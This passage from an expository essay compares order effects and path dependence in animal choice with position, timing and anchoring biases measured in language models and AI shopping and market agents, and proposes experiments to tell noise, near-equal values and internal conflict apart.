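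This race is between options rather than drives, because none of the competitors ranks the other outcomes. It can still produce order effects. If each response's chance of occurring at any moment stayed constant over time, the race would follow the Luce rule exactly, so a bottom-up agenda would affect the result.

A race with new, independent response times on every trial can't explain the mice's long runs, though, because with equal needs it would produce runs of about two choices. For a long run of food choices, the response to food would have to stay faster than the response to water for many trials, as it might if response times depended on a slowly drifting state. An experimenter could check this by occasionally offering a mouse only one spout. During a run of food choices, the mouse should respond faster to food alone than to water alone.

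### Values learned while hungry

An animal's past needs can also affect its later choices. In an experiment by Pompilio and Kacelnik, starlings learned about one symbol while hungry and another after they had eaten. Both symbols led to the same food, and the birds saw them separately. When later given a choice between them, the starlings preferred the symbol they had learned about while hungry, whether or not they were hungry when choosing. In some versions, the food took longer to arrive after this symbol, and the preference weakened as the extra delay grew.

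Pompilio, Kacelnik and Spencer Behmer reported a similar result for grasshoppers in 2006. According to *Hunger enhances consistent economic choices in non-human primates*, the insects preferred food they had eaten when short of energy to food they had eaten when sated, regardless of how hungry they were during the test. Kacelnik and colleagues cite comparable findings in pigeons and fish.

This is path dependence, because two grasshoppers in the same state, offered the same foods, can choose differently if they first ate those foods in a different order. Suppose a host gives a guest an unfamiliar biscuit before lunch and an unfamiliar cracker after it. If she learns as the grasshoppers did, she may prefer the biscuit a week later, though she might have preferred the cracker if he had served them in the opposite order.

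One valuation system is enough to produce this effect. Let V be the learned value of a food, r the benefit it would bring in a standard state, and h a number that rises with hunger. After each meal, the animal updates V by the rule

new V = V + α(h × r − V),

where α, between 0 and 1, is the speed of learning. If r is 3, and h is 2 before lunch and 1 afterwards, the biscuit's value approaches 6 and the cracker's approaches 3. If the animal later compares only these stored values, it will choose the biscuit whether or not it is hungry. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* shows that more detailed models, in which hunger changes how strongly an animal learns from a reward, reproduce the preferences that Aw and colleagues observed.

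The effect depends on how hungry the guest is during learning, which an experimenter can control by having her try the snacks on different days, in a random order, and equally hungry each time. If the order of the host's later offers still changes what the guest takes, values learned at different levels of hunger can't be the reason.

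## Order effects in language models and AI agents

A grasshopper's past hunger affects its later choices, and a guest remembers yesterday's snacks. But a language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, normally starts each conversation with no memory of the last. Experimenters can therefore give the same model the same options in two orders without the first answer affecting the second. They can also repeat an identical question to see how much the answers vary when the order stays the same, and in some models they can measure the internal activity as the model chooses.

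Order effects in a model can come from an option's place in a list, the timing of an offer, or the model's own earlier answers. These effects need separate tests, because a model can show one without the others.

### Places in a list

An AI agent is a language model that can act, for example by opening web pages and clicking buttons. Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, sent agents based on 17 models to a simulated online shop. Each agent had two product pages open in separate tabs and had to put one product in its basket. In the original trials, the two products had similar but not identical ratings and prices. Other trials used pairs with equal ratings, and then pairs with equal ratings and prices.

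The table shows how many percentage points likelier five of the models were to choose a product when they saw it first.

| Model | Ratings and prices differ | Equal ratings | Equal ratings and prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Nano | +88.8 | +92.0 | +92.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −35.4 | −53.6 | −42.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −2.0 | −10.5 | −47.4 |
| GPT-5 Nano | −0.3 | −18.6 | −43.9 |
| GPT-5 | +16.7 | −2.1 | −5.1 |

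A difference of 88.8 points means that GPT-4.1 Nano took the first product about 94 per cent of the time. Ratings and prices had almost no influence on its choice. Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved more like Rubinstein and Salant's chooser who maximizes a ranking with ties and takes the last of the options tied for best. It chose largely by rating or price when the products differed in either, and otherwise tended to take the second product.

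Thirty people also made 50 choices each between the original pairs. They were 4 percentage points more likely to choose the product they saw first, but the difference was not statistically significant. They didn't see the matched pairs, so the experiment can't show whether order would have affected people more on those pairs, as it did for most of the models. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and their makers have since released newer ones.

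Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, asked 30 models to choose between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum, up to $500,000, in ten years. Some questions set a deadline of one to five years, which only the six-month option could meet. A small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, still picked the ten-year option about half the time.

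A model could produce this result by choosing at random, or by always picking the option in a particular position if each option appeared there in half of the questions. Swapping the options distinguishes these explanations, and the researchers concluded that position was responsible. Without a deadline, the same model's preference stayed the same when they swapped the options. At least 95 per cent of the time, larger commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose the option that could meet the deadline. Some smaller Claude models also did so, but they used a crude two-way rule that failed when the deadlines were longer.

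Swapping options often changes their letters as well as their positions. *Prism-1* (Teng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) separated these effects in two models whose internal workings can be inspected. The table shows how many answers each change affected.

| What the researchers changed | Qwen3-8B | Gemma 4 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Letters only | 14.0% | 9.1% |
| Places only | 22.7% | 12.0% |
| Both, in an ordinary shuffle | 20.0% | 11.9% |

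An option's position affected both models' answers more than its letter did. Training the models on shuffled lists reduced the effect of shuffling to about 6 per cent, but further training hardly helped. Sorting the options alphabetically gives the model the same list every time, but the choice of A to Z is arbitrary, and sorting from Z to A instead changed 7 to 9 per cent of the answers.

Teng and colleagues also repeated identical questions to measure how often answers changed by chance. Repetition changed 1.3 per cent of the answers of Jev 1.13, a commercial model, while shuffling changed 4.7 per cent. For Mercury Decide, another commercial model, the figures were 0.7 and 7.6 per cent. Most of the order effect in both models was therefore not noise.

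### Why order matters in close decisions

*Consider, Then Choose* (Huang, Teng and colleagues, 2026) studied when shuffling the options changes a language model's answer. The models chose in a single step, without writing out any reasoning. In one task, they had to decide which of 20 requests a bank customer was making. On average across two open models and five sets of questions, one shuffle changed 18.6 per cent of the answers.

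To measure a model's uncertainty without giving it a list, the researchers asked about each option alone. The option's score was

s = log P(yes) − log P(no),

where P(yes) and P(no) are the model's probabilities of answering that this option is or isn't correct. They then converted the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The next table shows the results for Qwen3-8B with 20 options.

| Probability of the leading option, scored alone | Answers changed by a shuffle |
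|---|---|
| Below 0.8 | More than a third |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 30% |
| 0.9 to 0.999 | About 17% |
| 0.999 or above | 7% |

Most of this uncertainty was not visible when the model answered from the full list. It gave its chosen option an average probability of at least 93 per cent, even on questions where scoring the options separately had shown a close decision.

A small advantage for the option listed first could produce this pattern. Suppose a model scores chocolate at 2, crisps at 1.8 and an apple at 1, and adds 0.5 to whichever comes first. It chooses chocolate if chocolate or the apple comes first, but crisps if crisps come first. The advantage changes the result only when the leading scores are close. Longer lists tend to contain more close rivals, which fits another of Huang and colleagues' findings. Shuffling the options changed about 5 per cent of answers when there were 2 options, and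 between 17 and 19 per cent when there were 20.

These questions had correct answers, and nothing about them suggests that different parts of the model wanted different things.

### Making the answer independent of order

An obvious remedy is to rotate the list and average the answers. For the three snacks, the rotations are:

- chocolate, crisps, apple
- crisps, apple, chocolate
- apple, chocolate, crisps

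Huang and colleagues averaged the log probabilities across all rotations, but shuffling the original list still changed 9.3 per cent of the answers. If a place only added a fixed bonus to an option's score, the shuffle would have made no difference, because each option takes each place once and so receives the same average bonus. The effect of a place must therefore depend partly on which options are in the other places. Rotation doesn't remove that influence, because a different original order can produce different rotations. The three rotations of chocolate, apple, crisps, for example, all differ from the three above.

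Huang and colleagues propose a method called Runoff. The model first scores each option on its own, and Runoff keeps the three highest-scoring options, plus as many more as it needs to cover 99 per cent of the probability. Runoff then ranks these finalists by score, shows the model every rotation of that ranking, and averages the results.

Suppose the model again scores chocolate highest, then crisps, then the apple. Runoff shows it the three lists above, even if the host named the apple first. The original order affects neither the scores nor the lists built from them, so the model always receives the same questions. If it answers them the same way each time, its final choice can't depend on the original order. The model may still have a position bias, but shuffling the options no longer changes how that bias affects the answer.

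| Model | Ordinary list | Average over rotations | Runoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 22.8% | 11.6% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 14.4% | 7.1% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 13.2% | 6.6% | 0% |
| Jev 1.13 | 5.3% | 2.2% | 0.9% |
| Mercury Decide | 9.8% | 5.4% | 1.4% |

Each figure is the share of answers that changed after a shuffle. A few changes remained for Jev and Mercury Decide because these models sometimes give different answers to the same question. GPT-6 Luna always gives the same answer, so random variation can't explain why 13.2 per cent of its ordinary answers changed.

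Runoff also requires the model to read fewer options when lists are long. With 20 options and three finalists, the model reads 20 options one at a time and 9 in lists, compared with 400 if it reads every rotation of the full list. At that list length, the two open models were right 73.8 per cent of the time with Runoff and 74.5 per cent with rotation. Runoff did somewhat worse on questions that required reasoning, where the first step discarded the correct answer more often.

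In Teng and colleagues' method, Prism-1, the model reads each option separately after the same question, as if it were the only one. The model therefore never compares the options directly, and their order can't affect the result. The method then converts the separate scores into probabilities, which amounts to the Luce rule. After training, Prism-1's accuracy was within about one percentage point of the accuracy achieved with an ordinary list.

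Runoff and Prism-1 both make order effects less useful as a test for drives. A model that always used Runoff could have severe internal conflicts and still give the same answer in every order. A model that always used Prism-1 couldn't show the attraction or compromise effects that de Clippel and Eliaz attribute to a bargain, because adding a third flat could never change the odds between the other two. An experimenter looking for inner conflict therefore needs to know how a system turns the model's scores into a choice.

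### Offers that arrive over time

An agent may show no preference for any position in a list but still favour the first business to reply. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) describes Microsoft's simulated market, in which customers' agents search for restaurants or building contractors, exchange messages with the businesses' agents, and pay for one of the proposals they receive. When a search returned three identical businesses, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each about equally often. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, chose the third restaurant 57 per cent of the time and the third contractor 67 per cent of the time.

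The timing of proposals mattered far more than their position in a list. Every model favoured the first proposal to arrive, choosing it between 60 and 100 per cent of the time. Even in the trials where GPT-4.1 spread its choices most evenly, it chose the first proposal 60 per cent of the time and the third 13 per cent. A test of list position alone would have missed this effect in some of the most capable models.

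The researchers suggest that the agents were satisficing, or taking the first acceptable offer. That can be sensible if waiting has drawbacks or the proposals are equally good, but it can hurt the customer. When the search returned 100 results instead of three, the total benefit to customers fell by 4 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 and 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers had set GPT-5 to do very little reasoning. They suspect that agents with longer lists contacted more unsuitable businesses and then accepted early proposals from them.

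To find out why early proposals win, an experimenter could prevent agents from paying until all the proposals had arrived, then show the proposals together in random order. If the advantage disappeared, it came from agents stopping their search early. If it remained, the first proposal might have acted as an anchor. Vetoes between drives are a less natural explanation, because they protect what a chooser already has, and these agents hadn't bought anything yet.

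Liu, Chen and Zhong (2025), in *Large Language Newsvendor*, varied the conditions they gave a model first. A newsvendor must order stock before knowing demand. In the experiment, each item sold for 12 francs and unsold items were worthless. Demand was equally likely to be any number from 1 to 300. At the high margin, an item cost 3 francs, so an extra item gained 9 francs if it sold and lost 3 if it didn't. The vendor should therefore keep adding items until the chance of selling the next one falls to 25 per cent, which gives an order of 225. At the low margin, an item cost 9 francs and the best order was 75.

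GPT-4, GPT-4o and LLaMA-8B each played for 15 rounds, some starting with the high margin and others with the low. GPT-4 adjusted its order towards the previous round's demand 77.5 per cent of the time in its first four high-margin rounds, and 80 per cent of the time soon after the margin fell. Liu and colleagues take this persistence as evidence that the initial margin affected its later behaviour. But a model that followed recent demand regardless of the margin would show the same persistence without any order effect.

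A more informative comparison is between orders at the same margin when that margin came first and when it came second. Liu and colleagues report how far each model moved from average demand towards the best order, which implies approximately these average orders.

| Model | High margin, first | High margin, second | Low margin, first | Low margin, second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 181 | 184 | 172 | 179 |
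| GPT-4o | 180 | 172 | 158 | 179 |
| LLaMA-8B | 148 | 150 | 160 | 157 |
| Best order | 225 | 225 | 75 | 75 |

GPT-4o shows the clearest effect. It ordered about 21 more items at the low margin when it had started with the high margin, and about 8 fewer at the high margin when it had started with the low margin. The other models show little consistent effect. Each condition had only ten repetitions, so even GPT-4o's differences may partly reflect chance.

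After each round, the prompt repeated the model's last order, so a large order from the high-margin rounds could have anchored later ones. A further experiment gave the models the formula for the best order and raised demand to between 901 and 1,200. GPT-4o's average orders were then within about 0.1 per cent of the best, so any order effect could only have been small. This fits difficulty in calculating the answer better than a lasting conflict over what to order. All three models are now old, so these results are weak evidence of how current ones would manage stock.

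### A model's own earlier answers

A model can also respond to something it wrote itself. Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, had GPT-4o write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, or one on an unrelated subject, and then rate him. They told the model to ignore the essay and use its broad knowledge. In their second experiment, with 900 trials, they ordered the model to write a particular essay in some prompts, and in others told it that it could choose freely but that one kind would be more useful.

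The table gives the average ratings in standard deviations above or below the overall average.

| Essay | No choice | Nominal choice |
|---|---|---|
| For Putin | +0.85 | +1.24 |
| Unrelated subject | −0.10 | +0.01 |
| Against Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 |

GPT-4o's ratings of Putin shifted after it wrote essays for or against him under both kinds of prompt, but the gap between the ratings after positive and negative essays was wider when the prompt mentioned a choice. People in similar experiments also change their attitudes more if they believe they chose what to write. Psychologists often explain this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of acting against one's own views. Lehr and colleagues argue that GPT-4o has something that works like a human sense of self, though they acknowledge that the mechanism may differ.

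A simpler explanation is that a favourable essay makes favourable text more likely to follow. Essays written without a choice also had an effect, which supports this explanation because people usually change their views little when they have no choice. A critique, *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, reports that an essay's tone shifted GPT-4o's ratings whether or not the model had written it. The critics add that small changes in a prompt can have large and unexpected effects, so mentioning a choice could have changed the ratings without affecting any sense of self. Lehr and colleagues' *Reply to Cummins et al.* (2025) claims to refute the critics' evidence with new data, and denies that the original article attributed consciousness to the model.

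The model may also have recognized the experiment and produced the expected result. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) warns that models can do this with famous psychology experiments. In its tests, a single sentence giving the model a personality eliminated, weakened or reversed some effects. Dissonance experiments are famous enough for recognition to be a concern, so a less familiar design would be more convincing.

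Even if GPT-4o did adjust its opinion to match its essay, that would not be evidence of bargaining, because a single chooser might also try to be consistent. The essay was still in the conversation when the model gave its rating, so the study did not test whether writing it had changed the model itself.

A model's tendency to keep its initial answer is equally hard to interpret. *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure* (2025) reports how much disagreement from other agents it took to change a model's answer about green energy. The threshold was above 70 per cent for Gemini 1.5 Flash but between 40 and 50 per cent for GPT-4o mini. It also depended on whether the model had first answered yes or no. Such a threshold resembles a switching cost. But a model that answered yes may already have leaned more strongly towards yes, much as people in the free-choice experiments already preferred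 the items they went on to choose.

An experimenter could separate these causes by inserting an answer the model didn't give into the conversation, much as researchers in choice-blindness experiments handed people photographs they had rejected. She would attribute the answer to the model in some transcripts and to another agent in others. If the model defended the answer only when it was labeled as its own, apparent authorship would matter. Equal defense in both cases would mean that the presence of the text is enough.

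### Noise, near-equal values or conflict

Order matters most when a model is uncertain. That uncertainty could come from inner conflict between evenly matched drives, but noise and near-equal values can also produce it. The table shows how an experimenter could begin to tell these explanations apart with a choice between two options.

| Cause | Repeat the identical question | Swap the options | Slightly improve one option |
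|---|---|---|---|
| Noise alone | The answer sometimes changes | It changes no more often than on repetition | The improved option becomes a little likelier |
| Near-equal values and a weak position bias | The answer stays the same | The answer changes | The improved option can win in both orders |
| Strong position bias | The answer stays the same | The same place wins | The same place still wins |
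| Drives with vetoes, starting from the first option | The answer stays the same | The first option wins | The first option still wins unless every drive accepts the exchange |

The last two rows can look alike when the favoured position is the first. To separate them, the experimenter could offer an option that is clearly better in every respect. Drives with vetoes would accept it, but a strong enough position bias would still determine the choice. She could also offer two identical options, which would give the drives nothing to veto, as with the identical wines.

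Noise is easier to remove from a model than from a person. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, treat the model's internal score for each possible answer as a utility. When the model samples its answer, it behaves as if it picked the option with the highest value of

U = u + τε,

where u is the score, ε is a random number drawn separately for each option, and τ is a setting called temperature. This is another form of the Luce rule. At a temperature close to zero, the model almost always picks the option with the highest score, so any order effect that remains must come from the scores.

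Buchanan and Foster tested twelve models on choices between investments with different returns and risks. Moving an option could change its score, but usually changed the choice only when the model was nearly indifferent. The models' choices also hardly ever formed cycles. This counts against sincere majority voting among drives whose preferences form a cycle, at least for these investments.

Cherep and colleagues' shopping agents provide a rough test of whether conflict causes the order effect. A drive for quality and a drive for thrift can conflict when one product has a better rating and the other a lower price, but they should conflict less when the ratings and prices are equal. If this conflict caused the order effect, the effect should be larger in the original trials than in the fully matched ones. But it was larger in the fully matched trials for 14 of the 17 models. The comparison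 isn't perfect, because some of the original products were both cheaper and better rated, and the matched trials used different pairs. Still, near-equal values explain the result more naturally than a conflict between quality and thrift.

The same agents showed little sign of compromise when the researchers described what the customer wanted. Price became the main factor in their choices when they were told she was on a tight budget, and expert recommendations did when they were told she valued them. This resembles control by a single drive more than a bargain, although an obedient agent with one utility function would also follow its customer's wishes.

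Qwen3-4B's answers to Rios-Sialer and colleagues' deadline questions are also difficult to explain by conflict. If the model had one drive toward the larger sum and another toward meeting the deadline, raising the larger sum from $100,000 to $500,000 should have made the model choose it more often, unless the drives had vetoes that worked regardless of the strength of a preference. The amount made almost no difference.

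Liu and colleagues propose two competing systems in the models they studied, one analytical and one that relies on rules of thumb. Their evidence is that GPT-4 sometimes calculated the best order correctly and then changed it, citing balance or risk. But they inferred the two systems from the model's written explanations and didn't measure them. A single process that calculates an answer and then imitates cautious human reasoning could produce the same explanations.

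### Measurements inside a model

Rios-Sialer and colleagues examined the activations inside Qwen3-4B, which are the numbers each layer of the model produces as it processes text. They trained simple classifiers to tell from these activations whether the model was favouring the sooner or the later option. They also copied activations from one run into another and checked whether the choice changed. Several methods pointed to the same group of layers, in the middle and upper part of the model.

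In the model's activations, information about deadlines ran along a curved scale from seconds to centuries. Just before the model began its answer, the activations separated into two groups, one for runs that favoured the sooner option and one for runs that favoured the later one. The researchers could also shift the model's preference by adding a fixed pattern of numbers to the activations. The most effective setting they report multiplied the odds of the longer-term answer by about 3.4. Larger changes made the model's writing worse.

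This is more direct evidence about the cause of a choice than a record of accepted and refused offers, and it resembles the experiments that switched on thirst neurons in mice. But information that a researcher can read from a model doesn't necessarily control what the model does. The classifiers were most accurate at layer 26, at 99.2 per cent, yet changing the activations there had little effect. The changes worked best between layers 19 and 22. The researchers could also read an unrelated property, the reliability of a chain of reasoning, from many of the same layers.

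The measurements show where the model represents a preference for sooner or later outcomes, but not whether two competing drives produce it. The researchers measured one contrast, with sooner at one end and later at the other. A single setting for patience could give the same reading as a balance between two opposed drives.

The scores that Huang and colleagues and Buchanan and Foster measured don't settle the question either. Like the racing responses in the starling experiments, each score belongs to an option, not to a drive. None of these experiments tested whether a model contains two separate, competing rankings of the options.

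To test a model for internal bargaining, an experimenter could look for one internal signal that tracks the size of a reward and another that tracks how soon it comes. She would have to show that she could change each without changing the other, and that both were active before the model chose. That still might not be enough, because a model with a single utility function would also have to track size and delay. Each signal would have to support its own complete ranking of the options, and the two rankings would have to stay separate until something settled the disagreement.

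Evidence of bargaining would require linked choices, as in the test with chocolate and an early night. For a model, patience could require little sacrifice in one decision and a large one in the other. The experimenter could get the model's provisional answer to the first decision, then continue the same conversation in two ways, cancelling the second decision in only one of them. If the model withdrew a concession on the first decision after the cancellation, and the two signals changed as a broken deal would predict, the result would be hard to attribute to position bias. The experimenter would still have to rule out complementarity between the two outcomes.
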